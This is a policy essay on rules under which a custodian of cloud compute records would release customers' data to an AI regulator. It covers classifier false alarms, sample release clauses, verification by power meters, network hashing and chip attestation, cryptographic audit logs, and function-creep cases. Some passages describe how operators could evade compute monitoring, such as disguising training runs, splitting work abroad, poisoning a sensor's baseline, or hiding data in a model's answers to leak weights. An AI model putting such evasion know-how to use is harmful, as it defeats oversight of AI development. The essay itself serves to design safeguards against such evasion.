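Bills alone can't confirm that a customer was training a model, and classifiers raise many false alarms when training runs are rare. If ten of 10,000 workloads are training runs that the law covers, a classifier that catches 95% of covered runs finds nine or ten of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 workloads, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct.

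Those error rates are realistic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At that rate, it would raise about 306 false alarms among the 10,000 workloads. Its operator can adjust the balance between missed training runs and false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a setting that misses very little, and a provider to prefer one that seldom flags a legitimate customer. The written rule should specify the setting, because it determines how many innocent customers come under suspicion.

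Continuous monitoring can produce many false alarms even when few individual readings are wrong. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) detected training from the electric current that a chip draws. The method wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second readings while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. In 8.8 hours of monitoring one chip, it raised one false alarm. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if 20,000 chips each raised false alarms that often and independently, there would be more than 2,000 an hour. Using the method at that scale would require combining readings from many chips before raising an alarm.

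The order of the tests makes a large difference. Suppose the custodian first checks only the amount of compute, and 40 of the 10,000 workloads are big enough to reach 10^26 FLOP, including all ten covered runs. It then applies the classifier to those 40.

| | Classifier applied to all 10,000 | Classifier applied to the 40 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Covered runs caught, at 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms, at 1% | 99.9 | 0.3 |
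| False alarms, at 3.06% | 305.7 | 0.9 |

The real figures would probably be worse than those in the right-hand column, because nearly all of the 30 large workloads that the law does not cover are AI work on big clusters. That work is harder to distinguish from training than a weather forecast is. Even so, the false alarms fall from hundreds to a handful, and a person can examine every remaining case.

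This is the reason for releasing records in two stages. The custodian first runs a narrow query on coded records to check only whether any customer's total exceeds the threshold, and releases no names at this stage. The regulator receives an identified record only after a reviewer has confirmed the total, the customer's identity and the type of work. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar sequence for locating exported chips, with a cheap remote check for everyone and a physical inspection if something looks wrong.

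### Sample tiers

The following tiers are an illustration. They apply the two-stage approach to the regulator's tier and give other users simpler access.

| Tier | Recipient | Data | Form of access | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Quarterly national totals | Published table | The total passes the disclosure test |
| Research | Accredited researchers | Monthly chip-hours by region, with codes for customers | Custodian's server, with an output check | A panel has approved the project |
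| Notice | AI regulator | One customer's name, total compute and dates | Signed electronic notice | The sample clause below |
| File | The agency named in a court order | One customer's accounts, payments and locations for stated dates | Custodian's server, with copies only of what the order lists | A court order that names the customer |

Each tier has its own condition, so meeting the test for a notice doesn't give the regulator a customer's payment details. An agency that wants the full file has to persuade a judge.

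### A sample clause

This clause, also an illustration, covers the notice tier. It assumes that a law requires developers to report training runs of at least 10^26 FLOP.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | One customer's use, added up across all providers that deposit records, reaches 10^26 FLOP within 365 days. "Customer" includes every company under the same control. |
| Evidence and standard of proof | The custodian calculates FLOP from billed chip-hours, the peak rates in Schedule A and 40% utilisation. A reviewer recalculates the total, confirms with the providers who holds the accounts, and decides from cluster-level data whether training more likely than not used at least 10^26 FLOP. If not, the reviewer looks again each month while the total remains above the threshold. |
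| Eligible requester | The AI regulator, through two officials whose posts it has made public. |
| Purpose | To check whether the customer has met its legal duty to report the training run. The regulator may not use the notice for anything else or pass it on. |
| Fields released | The customer's registered name, its total FLOP, and the first and last dates of use. |
| Form of access | A signed electronic notice. |
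| Time limit | The regulator deletes the notice after 180 days, unless it has opened a formal case about the duty to report. |
| Decision-maker | A reviewer independent of the custodian, the regulator and the providers, who decides only whether the conditions hold. If they hold, the custodian must release the notice within one working day. If they do not, it must not. |
| Notice and right to object | The custodian warns the customer at half the threshold. The reviewer decides within ten working days of the custodian's calculation. The customer then has ten working days to object that the total is wrong, that the accounts belong to someone else, or that the work was not training. The reviewer answers within five. |
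| Expiry | The clause lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it in a public vote. |

The warning at half the threshold adapts ICANN's warning at 10%. In the 20,000-chip example it would come on day 73, which gives everyone more than two months to correct a wrongly linked account before a name could be released. If providers deposit records weekly, the regulator would receive the notice no later than about six weeks after the crossing, or around day 188.

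To object on the third ground, a customer needs a way to prove that its work was not training. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A customer could do the same for the reviewer, who would see the details without passing them to the regulator.

A short expiry date is also practical because 10^26 will mean something different in a few years, as chips and training methods improve.

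### Evasion

The clause works for a customer that splits its work between two providers, as long as both deposit records. If the second provider is abroad and deposits nothing, the custodian sees only 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the clause never applies. Fixing that would take an agreement with the other country or a condition on the sale of chips, because no wording of the clause can do it.

The clause counts companies under the same control as one customer, which makes it harder to avoid the trigger by splitting the work between subsidiaries. A drafter could borrow the broad definition of control in ICANN's contract, which covers indirect control through intermediaries, and control through contracts and credit as well as shares. Someone would still have to find out who controls a shell company.

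A customer could also stay under the threshold by training slowly. With 7,900 chips it would need more than a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the 365-day count would never reach the limit, but the model could be out of date before it was finished. A very efficient customer, running at 50% utilisation, would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 116, a month before the total under the clause's formula did. A drafter worried about this delay could fix the utilisation figure at 50% and rely on the reviewer to correct overestimates.

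Disguised training is the most serious weakness. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads it had not seen before. A customer that disguised its training well would still exceed the quantity threshold, but the reviewer might conclude that its chips had been answering users' questions. When the reviewer is in doubt, the clause favors the customer. Requiring large customers to prove that they were not training would catch more evaders, but it would also trigger the release of records from every big chatbot company whose records were too poor to prove it.

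The .wed case also suggests that somebody might set off the trigger deliberately. A provider that also develops AI could inflate a rival customer's bills so that the regulator investigates that customer. The customer has its own copies of the bills, and the warning at half the threshold gives it a reason to compare them.

### An urgent incident

Suppose someone steals a powerful AI model, and investigators believe the thief is running it on rented chips. The sample clause would not help, because release under it takes weeks and it covers only the duty to report. If the custodian has no emergency rule, officials will press it to ignore its other rules.

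A separate emergency clause could let an on-call judge approve a release within hours. The agency would have to describe the danger in writing and name a customer or a data centre. The custodian would then release only the account names, locations and login times for the relevant days. Access would end after 72 hours unless the judge renewed it, and a panel would review the case within a week. If the panel found that the emergency was not genuine, the agency would have to delete the records and could not use them in later cases. The customer would learn of the release only afterwards, by a fixed date, because an earlier warning might reach a suspect.

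The custodian should be able to release records quickly, since ICANN's escrow agents already have to deliver within 24 hours. Judging whether there is "danger" is harder, so the clause limits how much an agency can get before others have reviewed its claim.

### A request from a foreign government

Under the sample clause, the custodian would refuse a request from a foreign ministry, because the ministry is not the one recipient the clause names. The ban on forwarding the notice also stops the domestic regulator from obtaining a record and sending it to an ally.

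A foreign court order is harder to handle. If the custodian keeps servers or staff in the court's country, the court may be able to punish it for refusing. ICANN's contract allows a release when a "competent" court or government agency orders one, without specifying which country's. A compute rule should avoid this gap by naming the courts it recognises and requiring foreign authorities to go through them under a treaty. The custodian should also keep its records and staff in one country as far as it can.

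ICANN's escrow terms have a better procedure for court orders. An escrow agent that receives one must promptly tell the registry operator and ICANN, unless the law forbids it, and must give them enough time to challenge it. The same duty would suit a custodian of compute records, because the customer has the strongest reason to challenge an order. None of this prevents a foreign government from demanding the records directly from a provider that operates on its territory.

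### Automatic release or a panel?

Under fully automatic release, software would send the notice as soon as the total reached 10^26 FLOP. This would treat every company alike, because nobody could delay a notice as a favour or send one early out of spite. A customer could work out in advance when its name would go to the regulator, and an auditor could repeat the calculation. Panels are less reliable in these respects. They take time, their members may come to depend on the agency they deal with most, and a panel with little information may approve everything, as Europol did with its first 27 SWIFT requests.

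The case for a panel is that it can ask what produced a number, which the number alone doesn't show. ICANN's probes could not distinguish a technical failure from an unpaid contractor or a deliberate shutdown. Similarly, a joined total of 10^26 FLOP may come from a training run, a year of chatbot traffic, or two unrelated companies linked by mistake. A panel can also decline to act when action would do more harm than good, as ICANN did with .gdn.

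Wrongly releasing named compute records is more serious than wrongly withholding them. The custodian can send a wrongly withheld notice the next month, but if it sends one in error, the regulator's officials will remember what they read even if the file is deleted. Software should therefore be able to block a release on its own when it finds that the total falls short, but a person should check the facts before any release.

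Under the sample clause, the reviewer decides only whether the total is right, who the accounts belong to and whether the work was training. The reviewer does not decide whether the company deserves an investigation or whether the regulator has a good enough reason to want the record, because the legislature settled those questions when it passed the rule. A panel with wider discretion makes more sense for emergency requests, where no threshold can show how dangerous a situation is.

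## How can outsiders check that records left only under the rule?

An outsider checking a custodian has to find out whether the records are true, whether each release met its condition, and whether the list of releases is complete. Confirming one of these does little to confirm the others. A custodian that follows its rule can still expose an innocent company if a provider has inflated that company's bills. An employee can also copy a file and tell nobody, even when every bill is accurate.

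Outsiders can rely largely on cryptography to check the condition and the list, but it can't show that a bill was accurate when the provider sent it, or what an official does with a record after reading it. Checking those requires meters, inspectors and people willing to report misconduct.

### Are the records true?

A custodian can compare a provider's bills with its stock of chips, but the provider may have supplied both figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, describes six largely separate sources of better evidence: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper is about treaties between rival states, so it assumes a government may be helping the operator cheat.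 A domestic custodian would more often face a company that fears fines, and could accept weaker checks.

| Check | What it could expose | What the checker has to trust | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership | Chips missing from the declared stock | Manufacturers' sales records and inspectors | Ordinary audit methods, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Power meter on the site | More chips at work than the bills show, or undeclared training | A meter the operator cannot alter | Meters exist; detection of training at this level has worked in simulation |
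| Fingerprints of network traffic | False accounts of what a cluster did | Guards who make sure no other connection leaves the building | A 2026 design without a hardware demonstration |
| Signed receipts from chips | False totals | The chip's maker and its resistance to tampering | Basic features on sale, but probably hackable |
| Partial re-running | A false description of a training run | A separate cluster that the checker controls | Early research, with known ways to cheat |
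| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any of the above | Staff who will talk | Available now, but of unclear reliability |

Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier check chip sales by confirming the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. A provider that hid a cluster from the custodian would then have to explain where the chips it bought had gone. The method works best for chips sold after the checks begin, because the verifier would have to trace older ones through past resales.

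A power meter gives a second estimate of how many chips are running. If a provider billed for only 10,000 of its 20,000 busy chips, the site would use about twice as much power as the billed chips would need.

The pattern of power use may also show what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had passed off as answering users' questions, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two power readings a second.

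The only disguise that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Under a rule based on the quantity of compute, that extra use would bring the customer to the threshold sooner. The results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues have not tried the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

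Kimpson's measurements of a single real chip show that an operator could defeat a good sensor by secretly running training while the verifier records a baseline. The baseline is the chip's current during permitted work, and the verifier later looks for anything that differs from it. This method caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. But when Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely. It still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. The verifier therefore has to control both the sensor and what the chip runs during the baseline recording.

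Network traffic could show whether a cluster was really serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that computes a hash of everything entering or leaving the cluster. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the verifier. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96).

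Both sides can watch the cable that carries the hashes, so neither has to trust the other's processors, but they must be sure that data can leave the building only through the gateway. Even then, an operator could hide messages in an AI model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

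A custodian should not want this system for every customer, because it requires the operator to store far more sensitive data than a bill contains. It might help a customer that uses the sample clause to object that its chips were answering users' questions, not training a model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that signs statements about what the chip has done. Anyone could check the signatures, but only the processor would hold the secret key needed to make them, and tampering with the enclosure would erase that key. The processors in a cluster could combine their statements into a single claim, for example that training a model took less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

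Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists keys fused in at manufacture, a check on the chip's basic software at start-up, and a way to confirm its state to another processor. Baker and colleagues doubt that features like these would stop a determined operator, because lone researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of several leading companies. A flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

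A verifier can check a training run that a customer has declared by repeating parts of it. The customer hands over its code, data and saved copies of the model to a cluster that the verifier controls, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments to see whether they give roughly the same results. If the customer has falsified a tenth of the segments, a random sample of thirty will include at least one false segment about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If each segment is one ten-thousandth of a run of 10^26 FLOP, re-running thirty takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about nine days on 1,000 of the chips in the day-145 example.

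Re-running segments of training is feasible, but a clever customer may be able to fabricate segments that pass, and researchers are still working on tests to detect this. Re-running also requires the model and the training data, which a custodian of compute records does not hold and should not collect. Re-running makes sense only in a dispute, at a facility that both sides control.

None of these instruments can identify the customer. A power meter gives the same reading whether the account belongs to a university or to a shell company controlled by a foreign government. To identify the customer, an auditor has to compare the provider's accounts with company registers, contracts and bank payments. A new custodian could reasonably start with these audits, chip sales and site power meters, and leave the rest until somebody has tested it in a working data centre.

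### Did the release meet its condition?

Suppose the custodian announces that it has released a record because a customer passed 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders can't see the customer's bills, so they have to trust the custodian. An inspector with permission to read the bills could repeat the sum in an afternoon, and for a custodian that makes a few releases a year, this is probably the check that takes the least work. But the public and foreign customers would have to trust the inspector. The inspector might also arrive months later, after someone has altered the figures.

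A cryptographic commitment makes later changes to a record detectable. The custodian adds a long random string to the customer's total and publishes the hash of the two together. Nobody can read the total from the hash, but without the random string a rival could hash plausible totals until one matched. If a court later orders the custodian to reveal the total and the string, anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches the original hash.

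Opening the envelope reveals the customer's exact usage, though, and outsiders need to know only that it exceeded the threshold. A zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact like this without revealing anything else. For example, suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ, when one is red, the other is green and they are otherwise identical. The friend repeatedly hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them and shows them again, and each time you say whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would have to guess, and would be right twenty times in a row less than once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the friend that the balls differ, without revealing which one is red.

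In modern versions, software expresses the claim as a set of equations and produces a short file that anyone can check without exchanging questions and answers.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for secret court orders in the United States. Judges often seal the orders that let police obtain data from technology companies and forbid the companies to tell their customers. The numbers are large: in 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed publishing a cover sheet with basic facts about each sealed order. Frankle and colleagues replaced the sheet with entries in a public ledger:

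1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date when its secrecy ends.
2. The police agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the order covers them.

The public never sees a suspect's name but can check that the three documents agree. A forged order would have no matching entry from a judge. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for spying on a love interest and forging judges' signatures for about a year to keep the surveillance going. Europol could also have used a proof that two documents match to check whether SWIFT had received the same request that Europol had approved.

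The system was fast enough for a court to use. Each proof was only 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create on a computer with 16 processor cores. Checking that a request matched one particular order took a few milliseconds. To conceal which order it was relying on, the agency could prove that the request matched one of 1,000 orders, which took about a third of a second to check.

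The ledger also allows for public statistics. Each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders issued to Google, into twelve parts that are meaningless on their own and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts. The courts jointly compute the total without learning any judge's figure. Adding the figures of 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a certain number was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests.

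These were laboratory tests on invented data. MIT CSAIL (2018), the team's computer science laboratory, quoted Judge Smith calling the system a "proof of concept", and it is unclear whether any court has adopted it. Frankle and colleagues timed proofs that hidden values are equal. They mention "less than" as a possible extension, and a compute trigger would need a similar comparison to prove that the committed chip-hours add up to at least 10^26 FLOP. The calculation is simple, so this should be feasible, but it would need new software and new tests.

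The proof would also start from whatever numbers the providers had committed to, so it would be valid even if a bill were false. Some of the sample clause's conditions require judgment. The reviewer decides whether the customer was more likely than not training a model, and a proof can show only that an authorised reviewer signed that decision.

The purpose of a release is even harder to check, because it depends on what the official intends and later does, and neither exists as data when the custodian decides. Suppose the rule allows a release only to check whether a customer has met its duty to report. A proof can confirm that the regulator's request states this purpose and that the purpose is on the permitted list. But an official who plans to pass the record to a trade negotiator would submit the same request. Someone has to check afterwards how the regulator used the record.

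### Is the list of releases complete?

A custodian that can edit its public list of releases can easily falsify it. OpenSAFELY's public log, for example, depends on the operator leaving nothing out. A hash tree makes later edits detectable, and its best-known use for this is in web security. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out a standard for logging every certificate publicly, so that a site's owner can notice one that should not exist.

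Suppose the custodian has logged four releases. The entries can be commitments, so that the public cannot read them. The custodian hashes the entries, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains:

| Value | What the custodian hashes to get it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | Entries 1, 2, 3 and 4, one at a time |
| AB | A and B together |
| CD | C and D together |
| Root | AB and CD together |

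The custodian signs and publishes the root. Changing any entry would change its hash, the hash of its pair, and the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose entry 2 records a release about a developer, whose lawyer has a copy of the entry. The lawyer hashes the copy to get B and asks the custodian for A and CD. The lawyer then hashes A with B to get AB, and AB with CD to get a root. If this matches the published root, entry 2 is in the log. The lawyer can check this without learning anything about the other three releases.

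A consistency proof shows that the custodian has only added to the log. Suppose a journalist saved the root when the log had three entries, so that root was the hash of AB and C. The custodian now supplies AB, C and D. The journalist hashes AB with C and gets the saved root, so the first three entries have not changed. Hashing C with D gives CD, and hashing AB with CD gives today's root. If the custodian had altered entry 1, the saved root would no longer match.

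The proofs stay short as the log grows. With a million entries, an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes and a consistency proof at most 21.

These checks work only if outsiders keep old roots. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to these logs, warns that an operator could otherwise change a record and recalculate the whole tree. An operator could also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the public. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their standard does not prevent this. The custodian should therefore have to send each root to several bodies, such as a court, a newspaper and the providers' trade association, that compare what they receive.

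Outsiders can use the tree to check that nobody has removed an entry, but not that the custodian made an entry for every release. With certificate logs, browsers reject any certificate that is not in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to record them all. The equivalent for compute records would be a law barring regulators from using a record as evidence without an inclusion proof. That would discourage unlogged releases for court cases, but not releases to an agency that only wants to read the file.

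### Making the log entry a condition of opening the file

To control reading as well, the custodian can encrypt the sensitive part of each record so that decrypting it requires a log entry. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) compares the aim to the sealed envelope that Ryan, as a teenager, left for his parents before going out for the evening, saying where he would be. They could open it if he failed to come home, but he would be able to see that they had.

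Ryan's digital version keeps the decryption key inside a tamper-resistant device, which stores the last root it received. The device decrypts a record only after receiving an inclusion proof that the request is in the log and a consistency proof that the log has only grown. It also signs its current root together with an unpredictable value, such as the day's closing figure from a stock exchange, to prevent the custodian from giving it a private copy of the log. Outsiders can then compare that root with their own. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built a working system like this, which took about 5.5 milliseconds to decrypt a record when the log had 300,000 entries.

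A single device leaves everyone dependent on its manufacturer. The alternative is to split the key among several people so that, say, any three of five must act together. The mathematics is surprisingly simple. Take a secret number, 7, and a curve that passes through it when *x* is zero:

*y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*²

Each of the five holders gets one point on the curve, at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, where the curve's values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so any three holders can work out the curve and find the secret, 7. Two holders can't, because infinitely many such curves pass through two points. Real systems use very large whole numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that two holders learn nothing about the secret.

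For compute records, each provider would encrypt the customer's name before depositing it, and leave the coded usage readable so the custodian can still add it up. The five holders might be a judge, the independent reviewer, an auditor, someone chosen by the providers and someone chosen by a university. When a customer crosses the threshold, the custodian enters the release in the log and sends the holders the two proofs. Each holder's computer checks the proofs, then does its part of the decryption. The holders combine these partial results to reveal one name. They never assemble the key itself, because anyone who had it could open every file.

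If no more than two holders are dishonest, any group of three includes at least one who will insist on the log entry. The arrangement also works if two holders are ill or refuse to cooperate. If each holder separately had a one-in-ten chance of giving in to pressure, the chance of three or more giving in would be less than 1%. That figure is far too low if one government appoints all five holders, because it can press them all at once.

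Three dishonest holders can open a file without recording it. *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs*, by Chiang, David and colleagues, points out that they can even use cryptography to destroy the evidence as they do so. The paper proposes a form of encryption in which at least one participant unavoidably learns a proof that the decryption took place. That person could leak the proof at any time, so the others would be taking a risk. This may deter a commercial operator with a reputation to protect, but it does little if all three holders are loyal to the same agency.

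### What stays out of sight

Even a perfect log misses anything that doesn't pass through it. The table lists the main gaps and the human check that best covers each.

| Gap | Best check | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made after a lawful release | Audit of the recipient | Traces who opened the record, where it went and whether the recipient deleted it on time |
| Secret legal orders | Delayed notice to the firm | Tells the firm about the order on a date fixed when the judge signs it |
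| Collusion among key holders | Audit of the recipient against the log | Looks for names in case files that have no matching log entry |
| Insiders reading the screen | Unannounced inspection of the custodian | Checks who was in the room, what they opened and whether they had a phone |

Audits of recipients are the most valuable of these because they cover two of the gaps. They need legal backing from the start, since a regulator may resist letting outsiders read its case files, and a security agency almost certainly will. If a recipient refuses an auditor, the custodian cannot tell whether the time limit and the ban on forwarding are being obeyed, so the rule should exclude that recipient.

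Delayed notice works only if somebody remembers to send it. Judge Smith found that American courts often forget their sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. In Frankle and colleagues' design, the date when secrecy ends is public from the start, and anyone can demand the document after that date. A custodian could also send the notice automatically unless a judge posts an extension in the log.

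Even an unreadable entry could alert a developer under investigation. The custodian could avoid this by adding the same number of entries every week, making up any shortfall with blanks that look identical to real commitments. It could publish the true number of releases later.

An order served directly on a cloud provider would not appear in the custodian's log. Companies often find it cheaper to cooperate with an order than to object, and the order may forbid the provider to tell the customer. The law would have to put the same duty of delayed notice on the provider.

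Collusion is harder to uncover at a custodian than at an AI company. Baker and colleagues have some confidence in whistleblowers because so many people work on a large model. OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Three key holders and one official could keep a secret much more easily. Fixed terms, appointment by different bodies and a reward for reporting misconduct would help, as would the auditor's search for names without entries.

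The custodian can make copying by insiders harder by banning phones, requiring two people in the room and recording every file they open. Staff may still recognise the biggest customers from their coded totals, so the custodian should let very few people see those totals and show them rounded figures unless they need exact ones.

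## How do release rules widen without an open decision, and what limits it?

Quiet expansion is growth in the purposes, recipients or data that a release rule covers, without an open decision to widen it. A public log lets outsiders confirm that every release followed the rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule has grown. Officials can cause quiet expansion by interpreting a permitted purpose broadly, or by using an older law that the rule's drafters forgot. A fixed FLOP threshold causes it without anyone acting, because more customers cross the threshold each year. Several restraints slow this growth, but most of them fail once a legislature passes a new law. Early deletion still protects the records already deleted, because they can no longer be released.

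### Quiet expansion and open amendment

Scholars usually call the wider phenomenon function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like a small extension, but eventually the system does something different in kind, and people who accepted the old activity may object to the new one. Koops also uses argumentation theory, the study of how people argue, to interpret complaints of function creep as claims that the change needs a debate.

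Quiet expansion is a narrower idea and easier to check, because it depends on whether someone with authority to change the rule did so in public. Suppose a customer reads the custodian's rules in January, and in December the custodian releases the customer's record to an agency the rules didn't name. The expansion was quiet unless the customer can find a dated, published decision that added the agency. Such a decision would make the change an open amendment, even if the customer disliked it.

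An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, criticises definitions like Koops's for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that these systems normally take on new functions, so people should expect it. That is a sensible assumption when designing a custodian, since agencies will think of new uses as soon as the records exist. But expansion isn't inevitable, since the rules of the American airline-safety programme still keep airlines' flight data out of ordinary enforcement nearly twenty years after it began.

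### New recipients: Eurodac

Eurodac is the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. When it opened in January 2003, police had no access to it. Its purpose was to show whether an applicant had already applied or crossed the border elsewhere, so that governments could work out which country should handle the claim.

Interior ministers began asking for police access to Eurodac within a few years. The European Commission proposed it in 2009, left it out of a new draft in 2010 and put it back in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that nobody had shown a need for it. The regulation passed in June 2013, and from July 2015 police forces and Europol could search the database in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. They had to search other fingerprint databases first, and a separate authority had to approve each request.

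A further regulation in 2024 added names and facial images, lowered the minimum age from 14 to six, and made controlling irregular migration one of the database's purposes. The regulation's main provisions were due to apply from June 2026.

Eurodac is a clear case of function creep, although legislators openly debated and published each change. It is still relevant because each amendment also covered people who had given their fingerprints under the earlier rules. Eurodac keeps asylum seekers' prints for up to ten years, so in 2015 police could search prints given years earlier for an asylum claim. A custodian of compute records could avoid this by giving a new recipient access only to records that providers deposit after the change.

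### A promise that general law overrode: TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Phones running the app, and later small tokens, recorded nearby devices. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the project, assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. By the end of the year, nearly four in five residents had joined.

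On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand evidence for criminal investigations. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of the code when he gave his assurance. The police had already used the power once, in a murder case.

The assurance had been wrong from the start, because the police power was older than the app and covered data of every kind. No official had decided to widen access. A custodian's promise to release records only under its own rules would also be wrong if a general law let police, tax officials or a court demand the records.

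In February 2021, Parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism, and took precedence over the Criminal Procedure Code. The law allowed less than the police's existing power did, but more than the promise had. It was also a much better rule than the promise, because residents could read what it allowed. They would have had more reason to trust it if Parliament had passed it before they joined.

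### A purpose read broadly: Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside NHS England's secure data environment. The records included GP data that the NHS had collected for COVID-19 research.

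Whether Foresight counts as COVID-19 research depends on how one reads the phrase, because the pandemic affected almost every part of medicine and almost any study could be made to fit. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre helped the researchers get access, said the model was restricted to COVID-related research and that they were exploring how to expand its scope. But a model trained on the whole population's hospital admissions can predict heart attacks as readily as the effects of a virus.

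According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that GP data was being used to train Foresight. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in an RCGP (2025) statement that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope".

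NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it, and its case study still describes the project as paused. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) states that before the pause the team had not asked for any outputs to be checked, so no approved results had left the environment. The campaign group also says that the project was paused for breaking the rules and that the investigation report does not seem to be public. Without the report, it is unclear whether the review found a breach or only a failure to tell the doctors.

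This all happened inside a secure environment with approved users. An output check would not have caught the problem, because it covers only what researchers take out, and the dispute was about how they used the records inside. With compute records, the same dispute could arise over a purpose such as "research on access to computing power". A team might train a model on the coded records to predict which customers will start a large training run, and describe the work as a study of demand. The custodian could reduce such disputes by publishing a list of borderline examples with its ruling on each, and by requiring separate approval to train any AI model on the records.

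### A threshold that ages

A rule based on a fixed number of FLOP widens as more models reach that number, even if nobody reinterprets the rule. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models from twelve developers that were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Epoch could not tell whether another 22 models had passed 10^25 FLOP.

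Those counts are already well out of date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows an average of roughly two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Even at that pace, the 33 would have grown to nearly 70 by December 2026. The projected growth is much faster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in spending, hardware and the number of models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a separate forecast for the end of 2028.

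| Source and date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count for mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, projection for the start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
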